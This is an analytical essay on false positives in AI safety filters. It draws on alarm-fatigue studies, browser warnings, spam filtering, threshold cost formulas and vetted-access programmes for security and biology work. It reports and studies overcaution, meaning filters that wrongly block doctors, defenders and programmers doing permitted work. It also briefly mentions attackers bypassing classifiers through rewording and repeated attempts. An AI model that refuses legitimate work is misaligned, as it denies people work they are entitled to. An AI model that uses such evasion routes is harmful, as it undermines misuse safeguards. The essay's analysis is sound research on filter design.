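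When a company's customers share one account, a single malicious or careless customer could also take the service away from all the others. OpenAI cuts off a company's access to GPT-5 if high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, after a warning. The other customers would be right to call this an outage, since their own requests didn't cause it and rewording them wouldn't help. Safety identifiers reduce the risk by letting OpenAI block only the person responsible, provided the company can stop that person from opening a new account.

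## How do mistaken blocks affect trust?

False alarms can make people less willing to act on a filter's warnings, and mistaken blocks can make them less willing to rely on the product itself. Researchers have measured how people respond to unreliable warnings in laboratories and among millions of browser users. There is much less evidence about trust in AI products, and most of it is what users and companies say.

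Someone who no longer believes a browser's warning clicks past it. When an AI filter blocks a request, however, the user can only reword it, accept a weaker answer, give up or go elsewhere.

Honest users see only an AI filter's mistaken blocks, because the correct ones all fall on harmful requests. In the earlier example of a million requests, just under 1.9% of blocks were correct, and honest users saw none of those. Even if 99% of all blocks were correct, honest users would still see only the mistakes. Antivirus users, by contrast, may sometimes see their program catch real malware.

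### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' accuracy. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

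Matching is a costly habit if people can't tell real alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are real, someone who responds to a random 25% of them will ignore three out of four real alarms. They will also be right less often than someone who ignores every alarm. If a share *p* of the alarms is real:

share of correct decisions when matching = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If 25% of alarms are real, someone who responds to a random 25% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who ignores them all. Ignoring every alarm would still be a terrible policy if a missed fire did far more harm than a wasted trip to the door.

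People behave more sensibly when they can check an alarm. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people obeyed alarms without checking more often when a larger share of the alarms was correct. When the automation performed worse, they were more likely to look at other information before deciding. Users facing an AI filter know what they meant to do, so they can recognise most mistaken blocks without checking anything, but the block stays in place.

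Frequent false alarms don't always lead people to ignore alarms at work. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 alerts that warned controllers at five American facilities of aircraft getting too close; 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss real ones or respond late. Controllers often acted before the alert came, because they were already watching the traffic. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result is a reason to be careful about generalizing from experiments with students.

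Medical researchers have written a lot about "alert fatigue", the idea that doctors stop paying attention to computer warnings because there are too many. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked at 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave an operational definition of alert fatigue. Researchers often count how many alerts doctors override, which includes cases where the alert was wrong and the doctor was right to override it. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which would separate it from good judgement.

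### Where the 70% figure comes from

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an automated aid had to be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. They used 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison from −2 (the aid clearly hurt performance) to 2 (it clearly helped), then fitted a line relating the scores to how often the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

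It's easy to misapply this figure to AI filters, because it isn't a threshold for precision. An aid is also right when it correctly stays silent:

reliability = (correct alerts + correct silences) ÷ all cases

The filter in the example of a million requests would easily pass a 70% reliability test based on the share of requests it handled correctly, which was 99.5%, but would fail badly if the test used its precision, which was 1.9%.

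Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering whether to show controllers more predictions of aircraft conflicts. They removed studies without a suitable comparison, added three others and measured the size of each effect. Their 34 comparisons put the threshold at 65%, but with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between precision and how much an aid helped. Some of the experiments they collected show why:

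| Task | Aid right overall | Alerts that were right | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search, with no other task | 75% | 23% | Large improvement |
| Flying an aircraft alongside other tasks | 60% | 56% | Large decline |
| Operating a drone alongside other tasks | 80% | 89% | Slight decline |

One aid helped people even though more than three quarters of its alerts were false, while another made them do worse even though most of its alerts were correct. All nine comparisons in which people did worse with an aid came from just two studies, in which they flew aircraft or operated drones while doing something else. People with only one task always did at least slightly better with the aid. The 70% figure is therefore a rough guide to how busy people perform with optional advice, and it is weak evidence about compulsory filters.

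### Why people heed some browser warnings

In a much larger test, *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. The table shows how often they clicked through to the site anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

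Most users heeded five of the six kinds of warning, which is strong evidence against the view that people ignore all warnings. The result also fits the idea that people are more likely to heed accurate warnings. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, but certificate warnings often came from badly configured sites, as Herley had complained.

The large gap between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings suggests that design matters too, though it explains only part of the gap. Firefox stopped warning users about a site once they had accepted its certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a user who leaves one site and visits another nine times despite its warning has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users bypass warnings on some important sites, which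 could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. In a later experiment, design explained between a third and a half of the difference.

Chrome users may have tired of seeing certificate warnings repeatedly. The most common certificate error accounted for 56% of the warnings. Users clicked through warnings for this error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, and did so faster. This is consistent with fatigue, but people may instead have recognised a warning that appeared every time they visited a site they knew.

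*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes a later redesign of Chrome's certificate warning that simplified the text, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue. Users then obeyed 62% of warnings, up from 37%, but surveys showed that most people still misunderstood the danger. A better-designed notice might likewise reduce complaints about an AI filter without making the filter more accurate, so fewer complaints would not prove that it made fewer mistakes.

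False alarms can also damage trust in other, more accurate warnings. Felt and colleagues noted that people confused certificate warnings with malware and phishing warnings, which could hurt the reputation of the more accurate malware and phishing warnings, so they reserved the red background for those. An AI developer has the same problem if its cybersecurity and biology filters show similar notices and one filter is much less accurate than the other.

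Another remedy is to warn less often. In *HTTPS by default* (2025), Thompson, Acer and colleagues described Chrome's plan to warn people before they open public sites without an encrypted connection. Chrome would not keep warning about sites a person visited regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. People could still turn the warnings off.

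### What users do after a wrong block

Antivirus customers can respond to a false positive by weakening their protection, sometimes on the maker's advice. After Microsoft Defender deleted shortcuts in 2023, Microsoft told customers to switch the faulty rule from "block" to "audit". In audit mode, the rule would also stop blocking the attacks it was written for. A McAfee engineer suggested waiting before installing updates. Users can often tell an antivirus program to skip certain files. Skipping one known file is fairly safe, but skipping a whole folder also lets through any malware that lands there. These cases don't show how many customers weaken their protection after a false positive or forget to change the settings back.

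Users of AI models usually can't turn the filter off, but they can choose a model with looser filters before starting. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, published by the cloud-storage company Box in launch week, recommended starting with Opus 4.8 for anything plainly about security, so that the filter would not interrupt the job. It also told companies to measure how often they were sent to the weaker model, partly to support a later request for special access. The advice doesn't show how many customers followed it.

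The advice makes sense if interruptions are likely enough. Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being blocked, a block wastes *C* minutes, and the stronger model saves *G* minutes if the request gets through. A user saves time by starting with the weaker model if:

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If a block wastes 60 minutes on a long job and the stronger model otherwise saves 30, users save time on average by switching to a weaker model that won't be blocked once the chance of a block exceeds one in three. For a quick question where a block wastes one minute and the stronger model otherwise saves five, the chance would have to exceed five in six. People who run long jobs therefore have reason to switch at a much lower rate of false positives.

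Users have to guess *p* from experience, and their guess can go out of date. A doctor who started sending medical questions to Opus 4.8 in June would have no experience of Fable 5's improved biology filter in August. The wrong blocks could keep her from trusting Anthropic long after it had fixed their cause. The hidden limits on Fable 5 could have reduced trust in a different way, by giving users a reason to doubt any bad answer.

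Some users consider leaving the company altogether. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios in September 2026 that his users wanted to rely less on Claude. He was in a good position to hear such complaints, but his business also benefits when customers spread their work among several models. He said the interventions were only part of the reason, and the article gave no figures for how many users had moved. Mitchell quoted Varin Khera, whose security firm had tested Fable 5, as saying that ordinary terms such as "CVEs", the catalogue numbers of publicly known vulnerabilities, often triggered the filter. That explains why a security team might be frustrated, but it isn't evidence that the team left.

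A developer could measure this effect with its own records. It could compare users whose harmless requests scored just above the classifier's threshold with users whose harmless requests scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that the filter blocked only the first. If more of the blocked users cancelled or switched models over the next month, the blocks would be the likely cause.

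### Do false positives make people less safe?

False positives can reduce safety when people respond by switching off a filter that protects them. If a filter stops a share *d* of attacks and a share *s* of users disable it:

overall protection = *d* × (1 − *s*)

A filter that stops 95% of attacks but annoys 10% of its users into disabling it stops 85.5% of attacks overall. A filter that stops 90% but that 2% of users disable stops 88.2%. This assumes that the people who disable it face as many attacks as everyone else. If they are experts who know how to avoid malware, the loss of protection is smaller.

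The argument is weaker for the filters around Fable 5, because users can't switch them off and they mainly protect other people. When a harmless programmer moves to another company's model, other people are no less safe, because she was never going to attack them. An attacker might also move, but a correct block could prompt that too, so the resulting risk can't be attributed to false positives.

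But some filters protect the user. Microsoft's filters on Azure, for example, cover self-harm. If mistaken blocks drive someone in distress to a chatbot without such a filter, that person may be less safe, even though the original filter was compulsory.

False positives can also leave software less secure by slowing down the people who defend it. Box passed on a report from a researcher at SANS, a security-training organisation, that Fable 5 had sent basic forensics and incident response (dealing with a break-in) to Opus 4.8. How much this matters depends on what other models are available. If another company offers an equally capable model with fewer filters, defenders can use it and lose little, but so can attackers. If the alternatives are much weaker, a mistaken block hurts defenders more, but the filter also keeps more help from attackers. The case that false positives reduce safety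 is therefore strongest when attackers have found another way to get the help and defenders have not.

Rewording has a small drawback. If attackers copy the phrases that honest users publish, the developer may have to block those phrases, which would bring back the original false positives.

### When visible caution reassures people

Some customers approve of a developer's caution even when the filters get in their way. Box's article called Fable 5 "a well-executed release" and approved of restricting its most dangerous abilities. It noted that Fable 5 scored zero on two hacking tests where Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters, scored 88.4% and 83.8%. But it also said Anthropic's definition of a defender was too narrow. The zeros don't show whether that criticism is right, because a model whose filter blocks all such work will score zero whether the person asking is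 an attacker or a defender.

Outside experts disagreed about how reassuring the filters should be. Gidi Cohen, who runs the security company Bonfy.AI, said that releasing one model as two products honestly acknowledged the tension between capability and safety. Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, told readers not to feel reassured, because even lazy attackers had repeatedly got past such safeguards. Melissa Bischoping of the security firm Tanium expected the filters to make it harder for honest users to make big mistakes, but not to make the model inherently safe. A mistaken block shows a customer that the filter is on, but not whether it would stop a determined attacker.

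Governments may care more about caution than convenience. The stricter classifier of July 2026 probably helped restore everyone's access to Fable 5 after the export controls, including access for the programmers whose work it then interrupted. But the government was presumably reassured because the classifier blocked the reported technique, so a classifier that blocked it with fewer mistakes should have been just as reassuring.

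## How should false positives be weighed against missed misuse?

A developer should block a request when answering it has a greater expected harm than blocking it. Losing a good message is usually worse than letting spam through, so a spam filter should block a message only when it is almost certainly spam. For a request that might help someone make a weapon, a one-in-10,000 chance of harm could be enough to justify blocking. The same rule applies in both cases, but it depends on harms that nobody can measure well.

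### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Letting the request through has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when:

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_block

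Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Worse mistake | Block if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| Wrong block, 999 times worse | 99.9% |
| Wrong block, 9 times worse | 90% |
| Neither | 50% |
| Miss, 100 times worse | about 1% |
| Miss, 10,000 times worse | about 0.01% |

The formula assumes that a block prevents all the harm. If attackers can get around some blocks, so that blocking prevents only a share *e* of the harm, C_miss becomes *e* × C_miss and the threshold rises.

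It also assumes that the classifier's score is a true probability, which is hard to check at the low end. If the score is accurate, about one in 10,000 requests with a score of 0.01% will be harmful. To find even ten of them, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 conversations.

### Why a spam filter should be nearly certain

*An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) applied this rule to a filter that learned from examples. How much worse it was to block a good message than to let spam through depended on what the filter did with blocked mail. If the filter deleted it, blocking a good message was 999 times worse. If the filter returned it and asked the sender to write to a private address, blocking a good message was 9 times worse, though the two errors could count equally if the recipient didn't care about the sender's extra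 work.

They then compared each filter with having no filter at all:

total cost ratio = spam received ÷ (cost ratio × good messages blocked + spam missed)

A total cost ratio above 1 means the filter is worth having. The test collection held 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 pieces of spam. One version of the filter caught about 74% of the spam with a precision of 99.43%, which means it wrongly blocked about two good messages. Because of those two errors, its ratio was only 0.23 for users who deleted blocked mail. A similar version had a ratio of 3.73 when senders could resend blocked messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked, but was useful with a safeguard such as resending.

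Virus Bulletin builds a comparable penalty into its spam tests. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, give the current formula:

final score = percentage of spam caught − 5 × weighted false-positive rate

In the May 2026 test, the open-source spam filter Rspamd caught 68.0% of the spam but blocked 39 of 1,177 legitimate messages. The penalty for blocking legitimate mail, which counts newsletters one fifth as much as other messages, was 16.4 points. This reduced Rspamd's score to 51.6, below the minimum of 98 required for certification.

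The multiplier of five applies to rates, and the test contained about 83 times as much spam as legitimate mail. One wrongly blocked message therefore lowered a product's score by about 0.42 points, as much as missing roughly 410 pieces of spam. With equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, the same formula would make a wrong block only five times as bad as a miss.

### How the cost of a miss changes the best filter

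In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 were harmful, and the filter caught 95 of them while wrongly blocking about 5,000 harmless ones. Suppose a stricter setting would catch 98 but wrongly block 25,000. The table shows the total harm from each choice, counting each wrong block as 1 unit of harm.

| | Miss 10 times worse | Miss 1,000 times worse | Miss 10,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
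| No filter | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Original filter | 5,050 | 10,000 | 55,000 |
| Stricter filter | 25,020 | 27,000 | 45,000 |
| Block everything | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

A different option is best in each column. The original filter is worth having once a miss is about 53 times as bad as a wrong block, even though more than 98% of its blocks are wrong. Poor precision alone is not a good argument against a misuse filter. The stricter setting wrongly blocks about 6,700 more people for each additional harmful request it catches, so it makes sense only if a miss is at least that many times as bad as a wrong block. A developer makes this kind of trade-off when it widens its safety margin.

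### The case for a very low threshold

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a broad biology filter mainly because some misuse could be catastrophic and permanent. The company said in August 2026 that its tests showed the model could give malicious users significant help unavailable elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. It argued that sophisticated users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. If so, some of the most harmful requests will get low scores, and a filter that blocks only high-scoring requests will miss them.

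In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that "could have supported" the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases make the danger less hypothetical, but that wording leaves the scientists' intentions open, and five cases don't show what share of biology requests is harmful.

Irreversibility is also a good reason to start strict when the risk is uncertain and the developer expects to learn more soon. A developer that blocks too much can loosen its filter a month later, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. This argument supports a wide safety margin at launch much better than it supports keeping one indefinitely.

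Attackers can also try again. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. But most attacks need many useful answers, and repeated blocks make an account easier to spot. A threshold for single requests therefore can't replace checks on the whole account.

### The case against it

C_miss should include only the harm that this model adds. If an attacker could get 99% of the same help elsewhere, a miss that looked 10,000 times worse than a wrong block is only 100 times worse, and the threshold for blocking rises from 0.01% to about 1%. The reported bypass of Fable 5 was largely such a case, because weaker models could do the same tasks.

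Anthropic accepts the principle for jailbreaks. It has proposed rating them partly by "capability gain", which is low if widely available tools can do the same thing. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A developer could check capability gain for the requests its own filter blocks by giving them to weaker public models and seeing whether the answers are as good as its own model's.

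This argument has limits, because a stronger model may help an attacker work faster or more reliably even if a weaker one can eventually do the job. And if every developer excused itself by pointing to the others, none would have a reason to withhold anything.

Anthropic replied that the margin is a deliberate buffer, which is a reason to have a margin but doesn't justify any particular width. For that, a developer would need to estimate how many more harmful requests the filter catches with each increase in width. Anthropic gave no such figures when it explained the margin in June.

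C_block can also be large, because some wrong blocks stop doctors and defenders, so a single threshold won't be right for everyone. If blocking a defender does 100 times as much harm as blocking an ordinary user, and a miss still does 10,000 times as much, the threshold for defenders should be about 1% instead of 0.01%.

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an angry essay, argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and that this could lead to onerous regulation and delay new treatments. The complaint is mostly about the company's public statements, but regulation based on an exaggerated C_miss would affect every developer's users.

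The most serious problem is that assuming a large enough harm can justify any amount of blocking. If a miss is a billion times worse than a wrong block, the filter should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of misuse, and hardly any chemistry question can be shown to be safer than that. The developer chooses how much worse to assume a miss is, and outsiders have little evidence to dispute that choice. *Review of the CB risk determination* found that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1 relied largely on subjective evidence. It also noted that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of those risks, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to review for other dangers. Weak evidence doesn't mean the harm is small, however. The review also called for Anthropic to give the model more computing power in its tests,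 which could reveal greater abilities.

A developer's decision to release a model does put a rough upper limit on the cost it can consistently assume. In the example, the original filter lets about 994,900 harmless requests through and misses five harmful ones. If each harmless request gains as much from the new model as a wrong block would take away, the release is worthwhile only if:

5 × C_miss < 994,900 × C_block

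Releasing the model with that filter is then justified only if a miss is less than about 199,000 times as bad as a wrong block. A developer that believes a miss is a billion times as bad shouldn't release the model with that filter. These numbers are invented, but a developer could do the same calculation with its own. It would have to use the same C_miss when deciding whether to release a model and how much to block.

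### Testing filters before and during release

Measures that ease the trade-off either reduce mistakes or make each mistake less harmful. The most basic measure is to test a filter on samples known to be harmless. In Virus Bulletin's test, nine of the 11 products blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages and still caught over 99% of the spam, so a low false-positive rate doesn't require weak protection.

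Such a test can easily be too small. With no errors in 1,177 messages, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless samples with no errors. The samples also have to match real use, unlike McAfee's test computers in 2010.

A staged release catches some of the mistakes that tests miss. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and normally blocks 0.5% of them, and a faulty update raises that to 1.5%. The update causes 100,000 extra blocks a day if it handles all traffic, but only 1,000 if it handles 1%, where the developer sees 1,500 blocks instead of the expected 500. A developer can also have a new classifier score real traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic did when it tested its probe.

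A staged release can still miss false positives that affect small groups of users. If one request in 100,000 concerns toxicology, a trial group that sends 100,000 requests a day will send about one on that subject, and a filter that blocks all such requests will look fine. The developer therefore needs to add harmless toxicology requests to the trial. Staging is also risky if attackers are already using the gap that the update closes.

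Rolling an AI filter back to its previous version is quick, but it also restores that version's weaknesses. If Anthropic had rolled back its stricter July classifier to spare programmers false positives, it would have reopened the reported bypass.

### Making each mistake cheaper

Spam research shows how much it can matter whether a filter's mistakes are reversible. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, treats blocking a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as missing a spam message if the filter deletes mail, but as equally bad if the filter only flags it.

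An AI developer can reverse a wrong block by holding the answer for a second check and releasing it if the check finds no problem, but it can't reverse a miss once an attacker has read the answer. An email filter can flag spam and still deliver it without much harm, but a developer that did the same with a dangerous answer would give the attacker what he wanted.

Fallback reduces C_block to the difference between a strong answer and a weaker one. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a rare direct measurement of that difference. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gaps between their scores to Fable's safeguards. The safeguards made little difference on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing work, where Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. This result doesn't show how much the safeguards affect tasks that the filters routinely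 block. For cybersecurity and protein design, the page lists scores for Mythos but not for Fable.

Reducing the harm from each wrong block gives a developer a reason to make more of them, because a lower C_block lowers the threshold in the formula. Users get the full benefit of a fallback only if the developer doesn't use it to justify widening the filter.

A developer can also limit what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, because an attacker can steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product has Mythos scan a company's code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This lowers C_miss, so the filter can be looser, although a list of flaws would still be useful to someone who had stolen the code.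 The approach helps only with tasks the product's designers anticipated.

### Rewriting the classifier's rules

Better rules can reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through. Before its August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It also checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

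The 85% drop in biology fallbacks suggests that clearer rules can work well when the original rules are very broad. But Anthropic's announcement gave no detection rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any. Clearer rules also can't reveal a sender's intent, so for some requests the developer needs to know who is asking.

### Vetted access

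A vetted-access programme loosens the filters for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Suppose one request in 10,000 from the public is harmful, but only one in a million from verified professionals. If a particular request has a 0.5% chance of being harmful when a member of the public sends it, the same request has about a 0.005% chance when a verified professional does. A filter that blocks requests with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful should therefore block it from the public and allow it from the professional.

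Spam researchers used a cruder version of the same idea. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) let mail from anyone in the user's address book skip the filter. They assumed that a user would add a sender after five messages. The filter then checked only 618 of the 1,182 good messages in one researcher's mailbox, so it could not block the other 564 by mistake.

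Anthropic was already exempting some manually vetted users from its weapons classifiers in May 2025. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by April the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI responded to complaints about blocked defenders by saying that access should depend on who is using a model as well as on limits that apply to everyone. The programme is now part of OpenAI's Daybreak product.

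| Programme and tier | Work it is for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users each |
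| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Individuals, companies and governments |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations only |

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Vetted researchers can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that allow more biology work. The programmes are separate, so a security expert who joins the cyber programme still gets the ordinary biology filters.

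Approved users can still run into false positives. Anthropic warns that members may be refused or blocked on work their tier allows. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Daybreak Blue users. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets looser filters on older models but not on the ones most useful for finding difficult flaws.

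Vetting can also fail to stop misuse. *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on other safeguards as well. An approved employee might turn malicious, or someone could steal an approved account. An account with loose filters is worth much more to a thief than an ordinary one, which helps explain the strict security rules for members.

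### What it costs to apply, and who can't

An individual who applies to Anthropic's cyber programme needs a paid plan and a physical government identity document, and may also need to take a live selfie. An organisation needs multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to sign in, and must replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will ban long-lived keys and require sign-in methods that resist phishing.

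The Red Team tier requires much more, including background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of competence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also provide a recent contract, report or client reference, with confidential details removed. A competent new firm may therefore have to wait. Approval also brings more administration, because an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

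OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check, turn on Advanced Account Security and buy a physical security key that meets its standards. The programme isn't available in every region. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

These rules can shut out people who have already qualified. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been a member since April reported that a work email account wasn't eligible for the new security setting. Support suggested a personal account, which failed verification. Users in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* reported losing access without explanation, one of them after a single day. Such posts can't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI has admitted that it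 removed some Daybreak Blue users' access while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts individual applications for the tier that covers penetration testing, so freelance testers fare badly under both systems. Firms that serve clients also face extra hurdles. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service and doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. OpenAI sends companies with such products to a different programme.

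Money is the easiest obstacle to remove, although subsidies don't shorten the paperwork. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities* announces $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software.

Applying for vetted access may not be worthwhile for occasional users. If an application takes four hours and a programmer loses five minutes to a wrong block once a month, she would need four years to recover the time. Programmes for professionals also can't help a patient who wants to understand a blood test. Vetted access works best for specialists who are blocked often, so developers still need to reduce wrong blocks for everyone else.

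### Appeals with deadlines

An appeal lets a person correct a filter's mistake and gives the developer a labelled example for retraining. A deadline for deciding appeals limits the harm from a wrongful block, because admitting the mistake a month later does little to help a user who lost a day's work.

The developers' published deadlines mostly concern applications for access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It has set no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Two days is too long for a company that has just discovered a break-in and has never applied.

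OpenAI asks approved users to report a wrongly blocked request by sending its support staff the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID. A faster appeals system would take little staff time if few people used it. In the example of a million requests, the filter blocked 5,095. If users appealed 3.5% of those blocks, the same share as for Anthropic's account bans, reviewers would have about 180 cases. At ten minutes each, that is 30 hours of work. Easier appeals would attract more cases, including some from attackers probing the filter.

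A deadline also needs a default for appeals that reviewers don't reach in time. Approving them all would be reckless for weapons research, but rejecting them all would make the deadline meaningless. Anthropic has a sensible compromise for applications to its higher cyber tiers. It immediately grants access to any lower tier the applicant already qualifies for and continues to review the rest of the application.
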